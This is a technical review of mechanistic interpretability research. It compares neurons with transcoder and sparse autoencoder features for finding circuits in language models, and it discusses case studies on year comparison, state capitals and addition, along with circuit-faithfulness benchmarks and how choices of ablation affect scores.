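Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without sentence pairs, using zero in place of the value from the second sentence. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The ranking was the same when they tested the circuits with zero ablation. However, m was still the difference between the correct and the incorrect verb, so someone still had to supply the incorrect one.

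They also tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the smaller model, switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations again reduced circuit size about a hundredfold. Marks and colleagues needed about 50,000 neurons in this model, compared with 500 features, so a reduction of that size would roughly close the gap. SAEs with four times as many features did not give noticeably smaller circuits. But in the appendix on Gemma, they give no exact scores, describe neurons as competitive with SAEs rather than equal to them, and do not mention RelP. The Gemma results therefore support using activations instead of outputs, but not the claim that RelP removes any remaining gap.

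The evidence for edges is weaker. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have about 500,000 edges between them. To score each edge, they estimated the share of the later neuron's activation that came from the earlier one and multiplied it by the later neuron's own score. RelP reached a faithfulness of over 0.8 when it counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another and held the MLPs between them constant. This version did better than both integrated gradients and a version of RelP that also counted indirect routes.

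Arora and colleagues report that this circuit has about 100,000 edges, or 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of the 500,000 candidates. They also report "high completeness", by which they presumably mean a score close to the ideal of 0.

Both edge counts are far too large for a person to read, and they also seem larger than necessary. A circuit of 200 neurons has at most 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 edges, and such a circuit scored almost perfectly with all its edges in place. If the two tests are comparable, edge scores are much worse than neuron scores at identifying what matters. The evidence that neuron circuits are small comes from counting neurons, and the experiment does not show that they also have few connections.

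### Neurons as a replacement for the whole MLP

A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. As a baseline for their transcoders, they used the model's own neurons and set every activation below a threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds and compared reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated measures of interpretability. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did best on every measure, and per-layer transcoders also did much better than the neurons.

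The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. In the agreement test, neurons outside the circuit keep their average values over similar sentences, so they still supply whatever those sentences have in common. The circuit only has to provide the difference between "is" and "are". In the test by Ameisen and colleagues, the neurons kept in the circuit have to reproduce the complete output of each MLP on ordinary text, while all the others contribute nothing. Thousands of weakly active neurons can make up much of that output without affecting the choice between two verbs, so a few neurons can be enough to determine the verb and still reproduce the layer's output poorly.

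Arora and colleagues object that the thresholded baseline is not the simplest one. Ameisen and colleagues could have used the same gradient method to trace circuits through all the neurons instead of CLT features, but they do not report doing so.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) repeats the replacement test on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. The neurons again did worse than transcoders at reproducing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Their error was larger than the variance of the outputs, so predicting the average output every time would have been more accurate.

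The researchers then trained a correction consisting of one matrix per layer, applied to the summed output of the remaining neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, each matrix has about 6.6 million entries, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion weights. With the correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Other models showed the same pattern.

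This second comparison probably favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, and transcoders are not usually trained to do this. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders also match the predictions better after such fine-tuning, so a fair test would fine-tune both.

In attribution graphs, whether features scored higher than neurons depended on the transcoder. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, did not. Keeping every neuron in the graph raises the neurons' score to 1, because no error remains, but it makes the graph too large to read.

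### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoder features and neurons may differ less than these comparisons imply, because many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls these copies neuron features and looks for them in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A transcoder feature has one encoder vector, while a gated neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_up, so the two are not directly comparable. When a neuron's gate is wide open, its activation is close to g · u, which grows fastest in the direction u · w_gate + g · w_up. When g and u are similar in size, this direction is roughly w_up + w_gate if u is positive and w_up − w_gate if u is negative. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with its own encoder vector. Each unit's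 decoder vector is the vector the neuron writes to the MLP output, with its sign reversed for the negative unit.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, the features that passed also formed a visibly separate cluster.

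The table gives the percentage of neuron features among active features (threshold 0.7) and among feature nodes in attribution graphs (threshold 0.6). The pruned graphs contain only the 25 most influential features per token.

| Model | Active features, first half of layers | Active features, second half | Graph nodes, first third of layers | Graph nodes, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 53 | 15 | 56 |
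| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 55 | 15 | 72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42 | 52 | 27 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46 | 55 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 35 | 11 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 25 | 11 | 38 |

The headline finding, that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, holds for seven of the 13 transcoders. Averaged over the second half of the layers, the share ranged from 14% to 59%. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up only 7% of the transcoder's full list of features, but they are active so often that they account for 53% of the features active on a typical token.

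In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so these features are not exact copies of neurons. The transcoder seems to keep the neuron's direction but drop many of its weaker activations.

The researchers suspect that many of the other features are arbitrary. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that appeared in both. In transcoders with up to about 256,000 features, 62–78% of the recurring features were neuron features. Many of the others stayed close to their random starting directions.

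But this result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU, the activation function in Google DeepMind's transcoders and in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features were not close copies of any neuron. The researchers have no explanation for them. Most of the features in their JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting directions. It would therefore be premature to dismiss all transcoder features that do not match a neuron.

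An experiment on addition gives another reason for caution. In a transcoder for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 87 features that write to the part of the MLP output the model uses for addition. Removing the 63 that most resembled neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, a much larger drop than the separate effects would suggest. The researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of training, but these features may be a backup that matters only when the others are missing.

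### Which units are easier to read

Marks and colleagues' annotators rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons, but those neurons were coordinates of MLP outputs and other internal vectors. If there is no reason for a concept to line up with such a coordinate, we should expect low ratings, and they are only weak evidence about MLP activations.

The automated scores of Ameisen and colleagues do concern MLP activations, and transcoders also do better on them. But the same researchers found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations. In a later test on Gemma 3 4B, a language model saw ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to decide which of the two units a further excerpt activates. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from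 the full range. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for a prompt that activates the neuron only weakly.

Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, they found neurons in the middle layers that track whether the subject is plural. At the last word, neurons in the final layers track the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages.

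Other neurons are harder to summarise. One has negative activations on plural subjects in English, and positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of its negative activations mentions only references to objects or concepts, so a reader would not guess the neuron's role in agreement. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

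Transcoders have a clearer advantage for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the phrase. The text that activated the transcoder feature most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But on a broader set of 113 classification tasks, the best neurons matched or beat the best transcoder features on average in every model tested.

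Transcoder features can be more specific than neurons, but they aren't always. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active on that word, and none responded to red alone. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and the decoder of one had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' outputs. The graph from Google DeepMind's transcoder contained only copies of the three original neurons, with much the same mixture of meanings.

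### Training cost and fair baselines

Neurons take less work to use, because they come with the model, whereas researchers have to train a CLT. Anyone who wants to follow a circuit through the training of a language model would have to repeat or adapt the CLT training at each stage. Ameisen and colleagues consider the extra work justified because researchers do it once and can then trace any number of prompts, and because the resulting graphs are simpler.

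Any such claim now needs a good neuron baseline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends keeping about the 64 most active neurons in each layer and treating positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units. A fixed number per layer is safer than a single activation threshold for the whole model. In Qwen 3, the activation cutoff for the top neurons grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold would remove nearly all the early neurons or keep too many of the late ones.

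The researchers also advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons. That rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many small ones and send each token through only a few. One such model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 131,584 neurons per layer, while a typical transcoder for a model of its size has 262,144 features, only about twice as many. In the transcoder that the researchers trained on one of its layers, only about a quarter of the neurons had a matching feature.

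## Behaviours that several methods have explained

Two circuits can be equally small and faithful and still explain a behaviour differently. Researchers have used several methods, including analyses of neurons and of transcoder features, to explain how language models choose a year later than a given one, name the capital of a state and add two numbers. Agreement between separate methods supports an explanation, but how strongly depends on whether the methods could have disagreed. Disagreement is less likely if a researcher already knows the earlier result and looks for its parts.

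### Choosing a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit, found by hand, that does this. The paper scores the model by the total probability of all two-digit years after the start year, minus that of the start year and all earlier ones. GPT-2 small scored 0.817 out of a maximum of 1 on 10,000 sentences with 120 different nouns. Conmy and colleagues later used the circuit to test ACDC.

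The circuit was found with path patching, which changes what a component sends along one chosen path and leaves its other outputs alone. The replacement values came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. If the original start year is 1732, a component that normally promotes end years after 32 promotes those after 01 instead, so the model gives more probability to wrong answers such as 1715.

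The circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9 (counting from 0), and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLP 8 mostly passes information on to later MLPs. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of them. To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real sentences and gave the rest of the model the sentences with 01. The score was 0.727, or 89% of the unmodified model's score. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −0.366.

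They also patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10, and patching most of them had almost no effect. The combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly computed greater-than, but no single neuron could do so alone. Each neuron writes a multiple of a fixed vector, so it promotes the same years on every prompt, and the start year changes only how strongly it promotes them.

Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the task with transcoders. On a single prompt, their path search led from features in MLP 10 back through head 1 of layer 9. They then ran the model on "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" with YY set to each value from 00 to 99. The MLP 10 features whose activations varied most respond to start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. The strongest fixed connections from these features back through the head led to first-layer features for two-digit numbers.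 This would be unlikely by chance, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

The two studies agree on the components but differ slightly on how they connect. Dunefsky and colleagues traced an edge from head 1 of layer 9 to MLP 10, and say this corroborates the earlier work. But in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, this head mainly feeds MLP 9, and MLP 10 gets most of its input from MLPs 8 and 9. Both edges could be real, since the head's output stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. The methods also measure different things. Path patching measures how much worse the model's answer gets when a path carries the wrong year, while the path search adds up contributions to one feature's activation.

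In the transcoder study, Dunefsky and colleagues also compared features with neurons. They ranked the units of each kind in MLP 10 by how much their activations varied across the 100 prompts, kept the top few, and set the others to zero. The features scored higher with fewer than 24 units. At 24, the transcoder's score dropped sharply, and they traced the drop to the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally. They also plotted the results without this feature, but removing it after seeing that it lowered the score gave the transcoder an advantage that the neurons did not get.

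Ranking by variance may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage, because it can miss a neuron whose activation changes little but which writes a large vector. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. On subject–verb agreement, a better estimate of importance (RelP) made neuron circuits noticeably smaller. The comparison shows that a few high-variance features contribute more to this task than a few high-variance neurons, but a different ranking might narrow the gap.

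### A cross-layer transcoder on the same task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features, trained on GPT-2 small. Goodfire built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph shows a dense group of features leading from the token "11" to the end of the prompt, which fits both earlier studies. Goodfire then took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers and tested the combined set on about 100 start years.

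Some of these features perform something like a greater-than comparison. One promotes years above about 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14, promotes answers from about 10 to 30, and suppresses higher ones. A third is active only when the start year is 11.

Other features seem out of place. One is active for start years below 27 and promotes low numbers over high ones, although it ranks 14th of 137 by influence. Another responds to odd start years and promotes even answers. In ordinary text, this second feature is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general.

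Goodfire compared its results with the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had described. It plotted each feature's effect on every possible answer for every start year, and the plots had vertical stripes like those in the neuron plots. Like a neuron, a CLT feature writes fixed vectors, so a new start year can only make the same pattern stronger or weaker. Any such plot will therefore have stripes, and the similarity is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

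Some of the leading CLT features depend much less on the start year than the neurons do, and others respond to a much narrower range. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from several prompts might give a cleaner circuit, and suspects that other start years have narrow features of their own. In a later review of such replications, Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how training for sparsity shapes transcoders.

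Dunefsky and colleagues also found their features in layer 10, whereas all nine that Goodfire describes seem to read from layers 7 to 9. This assumes that Goodfire numbered the CLT's features layer by layer, as the one layer it names suggests. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer. The two findings may be compatible, because a CLT feature in layer 8 can write directly to the output of MLP 10. But the difference makes the two sets of features hard to match, and the CLT may have merged steps that GPT-2 small takes one after another in MLPs 8 to 11.

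The model was the same in all three studies, but the prompts and tests were not.

| Study | Units | Prompts used to choose them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs and neurons | 490 sentences | Patch everything outside the circuit |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoder features | One for the paths, 100 for the features | Set all but the top features of MLP 10 to zero |
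| Goodfire | CLT features | One | No ablation or steering |

A mistake that GPT-2 small makes can serve as a shared test. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should choose an earlier year, but it still prefers later ones. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit here. If the transcoder features describe that circuit, they should also be active on these sentences, and suppressing them should make the mistake less common.

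### Naming the capital of a state

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by using a direct association it had learned between Dallas and Austin. A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found the two-step route in an attribution graph built with a CLT. Arora and colleagues then looked for the same route among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

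They used RelP to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5%. They also removed 12 neurons that turned up in every circuit, whatever the task. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 by hand because their automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fall into six groups that match the categories from the Haiku study:

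- six neurons for "capital"
- six for "state"
- two for "Dallas"
- two for "Texas"
- four that promote the name of a capital
- three that promote "Austin"

Some of the diagram's labels make the neurons look more specific than they are. According to the descriptions, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". These neurons may still play the assigned role on this question.

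Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

The two studies shared a question but used different models, units and ways of estimating importance. Arora and colleagues also had to reword the prompt for a chat model. The studies have no common measure, such as a faithfulness score, for comparing their circuits.

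### Groups chosen after the answer was known

The match between the six groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew the Haiku categories when they chose the neurons. They left out 234 of the 257 neurons (91%). With that many descriptions to choose from, someone with different categories in mind might also have found a few neurons for each.

Several groups of neurons would probably appear whatever mechanism the model used. The question contains "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the answer is "Austin", so we should expect some neurons to respond to those words and others to promote that answer, even in a model that had memorised the answer. The "Texas" group is more informative because "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. But it has only two neurons, and the model might activate them because Dallas is in Texas without using them to find the capital.

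Steering provides better evidence, because Arora and colleagues' choice of which neurons to call "Texas" did not determine what Llama would do when they suppressed them. Llama still answered with a state capital, but for a different state, as the two-step account predicts. They selected a single steering factor for each group, and the result would be less impressive if they had tried many and reported the one that worked best. Steering the "Austin" group is a much weaker test, because changing neurons that directly promote the answer will tend to change the answer.

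The most convincing test uses one neuron from the group that promotes capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation on all 50 questions in their dataset, most of which they had not used to choose the 23 neurons. In most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So the neuron seems to help with the step from state to capital in general, not just for Texas.

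These experiments measured only the final answer, so they do not show whether suppressing the "Texas" neurons weakens the neurons that promote "Austin", as an edge between the two groups would imply. One could also test the selection by asking people who have never seen the Haiku graph to sort all 257 neurons, or by looking for groups that fit a false chain, such as one from Dallas through a river to the capital. If the false chain gave equally tidy groups, the original grouping would be weak evidence for the original chain.

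Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for a third model, Gemma-2-2B, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In it, features for Texas lead to features promoting "Austin", but there are also paths straight from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to use both the two-step route and the memorised association. A simplified diagram can leave out how much a model relies on the direct path, and two models could differ in this even if they shared all six groups.

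### Adding two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues used CLT features to study addition in Haiku and in their 18-layer model. Some features track the last digit of the sum and others its approximate size, so the model can work on both in parallel. For 57 + 39, one path might compute that the sum ends in 6 and another that it lies between 92 and 101. Only 96 fits both. Lindsey and colleagues call such features lookup-table features because they correspond to particular combinations of inputs.

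Arora and colleagues looked for the same kinds of unit among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They again knew what they were looking for, but this time they searched by a fixed rule. For each possible last digit, they measured how well a neuron's attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from all others. This is the probability that a random sum ending in that digit gets a higher score than a random sum ending in a different one, so 0.5 is chance.

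For each of the ten possible last digits of a sum, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron that scored above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 scored 0.998. Chance can't explain such high scores, even in a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons. With 1,000 sums in the class and 9,000 outside it, random variation would rarely move a score by more than 0.05. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but these had noisier patterns, and they think these neurons may track the approximate sum instead.

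They then ran the same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter in base 10, and all scores stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. The state-capitals comparison had no such control, so the agreement on addition is more convincing, even though the models again differed. It also fits the work of Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who had already found neurons with these roles, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

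The addition results are also a reason to distrust how the 23 neurons for state capitals were selected. The automatic descriptions rarely mention last digits. One neuron separates sums ending in 7 almost perfectly, but its description is about years in discussions of American presidents. Anyone who picked neurons by their descriptions would have missed it, and the 234 neurons left out of the Dallas diagram may include others with misleading descriptions.

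### Lookup tables and clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of addition. They present evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds like a spring, and add them with trigonometry. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and its angle around the helix gives something like its last digit. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles, much as one moves the hand of a clock, so researchers call this the clock account.

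Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs do not seem to recover this helical structure. They suggest that transcoders "shatter" it because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. The helix also appears only when researchers compare many numbers, whereas each graph covers a single prompt.

Both descriptions can fit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model represents each last digit d as a point on a circle, at an angle of 36° × d. On the clock account, it adds 7 and 9 by adding their angles, 252° and 324°. The sum is 576°, or one full turn plus 216°, the angle for 6.

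Now suppose a transcoder has one feature for every pair of last digits. If a and b are the last digits of the two numbers, the feature for 7 and 9 has the activation

ReLU(cos(36° · (a − 7)) + cos(36° · (b − 9)) − 1.9)

and writes the point for 6. Each cosine measures how close a digit's point is to the one the feature is looking for, which an encoder vector can compute as a dot product. If both digits match, the activation is 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1. If either is off by one, the cosines add up to at most 1.81 and the feature is inactive. A hundred such features, one for each pair, give the same result as adding the angles for any two whole numbers.

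Telling the accounts apart would require putting the model into a state that no whole number produces. Moving only the first digit half a step, to 7.5, would barely help. The features for the pairs (7, 9) and (8, 9) would both be partly active, and together they would write a vector in the same direction as the clock would, at 97% of its normal length. But if both digits move half a step, to 7.5 and 9.5, the clock account predicts a sum of 17 and therefore a clear 7, whereas the lookup features almost switch off and their combined output shrinks to about 8% of normal length.

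The accounts may also describe different stages of the same computation. All the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are in layers 19 to 31 of Llama's 32 layers (counting from 0). Earlier layers could have added the angles, and these neurons could then turn the resulting point on the circle into a digit. The neuron results do not test this, because they show which neurons contribute to the answer, not how the model got the information about the sum.

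A clear geometric pattern also needs causal tests. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering MLP 8 lie along a curve in order of start year, but removing the dimensions that showed this pattern hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 0.817 to 0.647. The model may represent years in order without relying much on that order to compare them.

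### Stages, units and edges

The explanations mostly agree on the stages of each computation. Different methods find that GPT-2 small carries the start year to the end of the sentence before late layers promote later years, that several models activate a representation of Texas before naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and that separate units handle last digits and approximate size in addition problems. But these stages follow closely from the tasks. A model can't choose a later year unless the start year reaches the position where it answers, so two quite different mechanisms could share that stage.

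Methods can also agree on the stages of a computation even though one of them doesn't find every part. Arora and colleagues repeated a CLT study of antonyms with prompts in nine languages. They found neurons for the language of the prompt, the meaning of the word, and the scale on which it has an opposite, such as temperature, but no neuron that represented "opposite" on every prompt. In the state-capitals circuit, by contrast, one neuron had played a consistent role across questions.

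Individual units can be matched only within the same model, so the published comparisons with Haiku can't be used for this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* connects features with neurons for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where many of the transcoder features it found resemble single neurons. For greater-than, researchers could compare all the units in GPT-2 small over the same 100 start years. A CLT feature and a neuron that are active for the same years and promote the same answers are good candidates for a match, and ablating each in turn would show whether they have the same effect.

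Methods have agreed most on edges between large components. For example, all the edges ACDC found for greater-than belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. There is much less evidence of agreement on edges between features. Even the edge into MLP 10 depends on the method, since it comes mainly from earlier MLPs in one study and from an attention head in the other.

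## How consistent circuits are across methods, data and scoring choices

In case studies, researchers compare a few explanations at a time, usually already knowing the earlier result. Other researchers compare circuits by a fixed rule, either by ranking many discovery methods by their scores on the same tasks or by running discovery repeatedly and checking whether the circuits contain the same parts.

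### Scores on a common benchmark

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, has four tasks. Two are familiar from earlier work: the sentences about Mary and John, and addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The other two are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the answer, and science questions for schoolchildren. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some models can't do some tasks, so the main results cover 11 combinations of model and task.

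Mueller and colleagues think faithfulness has been used for two different purposes, so they report two scores. Both are based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, measured as the share of edges kept. The distance from the model is the area between this curve and 1, so lower is better. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, which is higher if the circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the model does.

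The table gives both scores for several methods on a private test set from the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell shows the distance, then the performance ratio.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
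| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Filtering of unstable edges | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

The two numbers in a cell can't come from the same circuits. If the hybrid ensemble's circuits for GPT-2 small had an average faithfulness of 2.43, their average distance from 1 would be at least 1.43, not 0.03. Presumably each method chose edges by absolute score for the distance and by signed score for the performance ratio, leaving out edges that work against the right answer. The ratio therefore measures something other than how well a circuit explains the model.

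In the original MIB benchmark, integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Integrated gradients over activations, which Marks and colleagues use for sparse features, came close on the distance score but takes longer to run. A method that learns which edges to mask was also competitive. Circuits chosen node by node did much worse, partly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

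Three teams entered the circuit track of the shared task. One team averaged the scores from the three kinds of attribution patching in the table. Its hybrid version added a fourth method, which learns a mask starting from one set of those scores. This hybrid had the highest performance ratios, but the team reports results for only three of the 11 combinations. Another team resampled the training examples and removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples. This gave very low distances on most tasks, but 0.45 for Llama on the multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. A third team's method, which scores whole paths, had a distance of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. A method's rank on one model is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another.

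The small distances near the top of the table are also weak evidence about small circuits. Random circuits in GPT-2 small score 0.75 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is exactly what results if faithfulness is 0 for every circuit with up to half the edges and 1 for the full graph. Half of the score depends on circuits that contain more than half of the model. In the graph of 32,000 edges that ACDC searched, 1% is 320 edges, which is already a lot for a person to read. A method could fail completely on every circuit up to that size, be perfect from 2% upwards, and still have a distance of only about 0.015.

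### Where features fit into the benchmark

Neither the original tables nor those of the shared task include a circuit made of SAE or transcoder features. Entering one would raise the question of how to measure its size. For circuits that contain only part of a component, MIB counts

|C| = Σ (units of u in the circuit / all units of u)

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges and u is the component each edge starts from. One coordinate of a 512-dimensional vector counts as 1/512 of an edge. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many features as that, so by the same rule one feature would count as 1/32,768. A circuit of 100 features would look 64 times smaller than a circuit of 100 coordinates, simply because the SAE is wide. The rule also doesn't settle how much an error node should cost.

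MIB does test SAE features in its other track, which covers single variables instead of circuits. A researcher writes a short program that does the task using a variable, such as the position of the right answer among the options. The test runs the program on one prompt, but with this variable set to its value from a second prompt. It makes the same swap in a chosen set of units in the language model, then checks whether the program and the model give the same output. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which they agree.

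Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose units, once from SAE features and once from the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream. For the position of the answer to the easier science questions, averaged over layers, the features scored 54% in Gemma and the coordinates 63%. In Llama, the scores were 55% and 69%. For the carried digit in addition, the features scored 32% and the coordinates 33% in Gemma, compared with 41% and 52% in Llama. A method that learns its own directions from labelled examples was generally best for the position of the answer.

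This result is awkward for SAEs because Arora and colleagues found that units like residual-stream coordinates make large, inefficient circuits. But the score doesn't account for how many units the mask selects. Hundreds of coordinates can jointly carry a variable that no single one represents, and someone reading the circuit would still prefer a few features. The result shows that SAEs don't make a known variable easier to manipulate, but it doesn't test how small or readable their circuits are. The comparison also included no transcoders.

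### How much the ablation changes a score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation affects faithfulness enough to reverse the ranking of discovery methods. One reason is that the replacement values partly determine what the circuit has to do. If they come from a sentence with a random third name, the circuit only has to prefer "Mary" to that name, but if they come from a sentence that swaps the roles of Mary and John, it has to tell the two apart.

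MIB addresses this by using the same counterfactual prompts for every method. This makes scores comparable, but the scoring can still favour some methods. On the names task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 (lower is better) when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit, and 0.28 when it used averages. The test also used counterfactual values, so it favoured the first version. On the network with a known circuit, the version with averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

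Another response is to report several scores. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs with six diagnostics. They ran six discovery methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. In the table, "patching" means moving everything outside the circuit towards its value on the other prompt, and "zero ablation" means setting it to zero. The last column counts how many of a method's 15 highest-ranked nodes are among 15 attention heads known from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

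| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| With an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Learned mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The method with an adaptive path recovers the most known heads and ties for first place under patching, but it comes second to last under zero ablation. ACDC's low scores probably reflect the set-up more than the method, since Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

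Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Its circuit scores well on both tests, yet its top 15 nodes include none of the known heads, and 12 of them are MLP layers. Seth and colleagues interpret this as a faithful circuit that differs from the published one. However, the overlap covers only the top 15 nodes, while the scores are for the whole selection, which may include the known heads further down. These selections can be very large. At the same setting in Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit kept 371 of 528 nodes, and 70% of a model should do much of what the whole model does. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for this task beat a random one of equal size by a factor of only 1.2.

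Changing the ablation can even reverse what a circuit appears to do. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. Under zero ablation it scored −2.61, which means that its output on harmful requests was further towards compliance than the full model's output on harmless ones.

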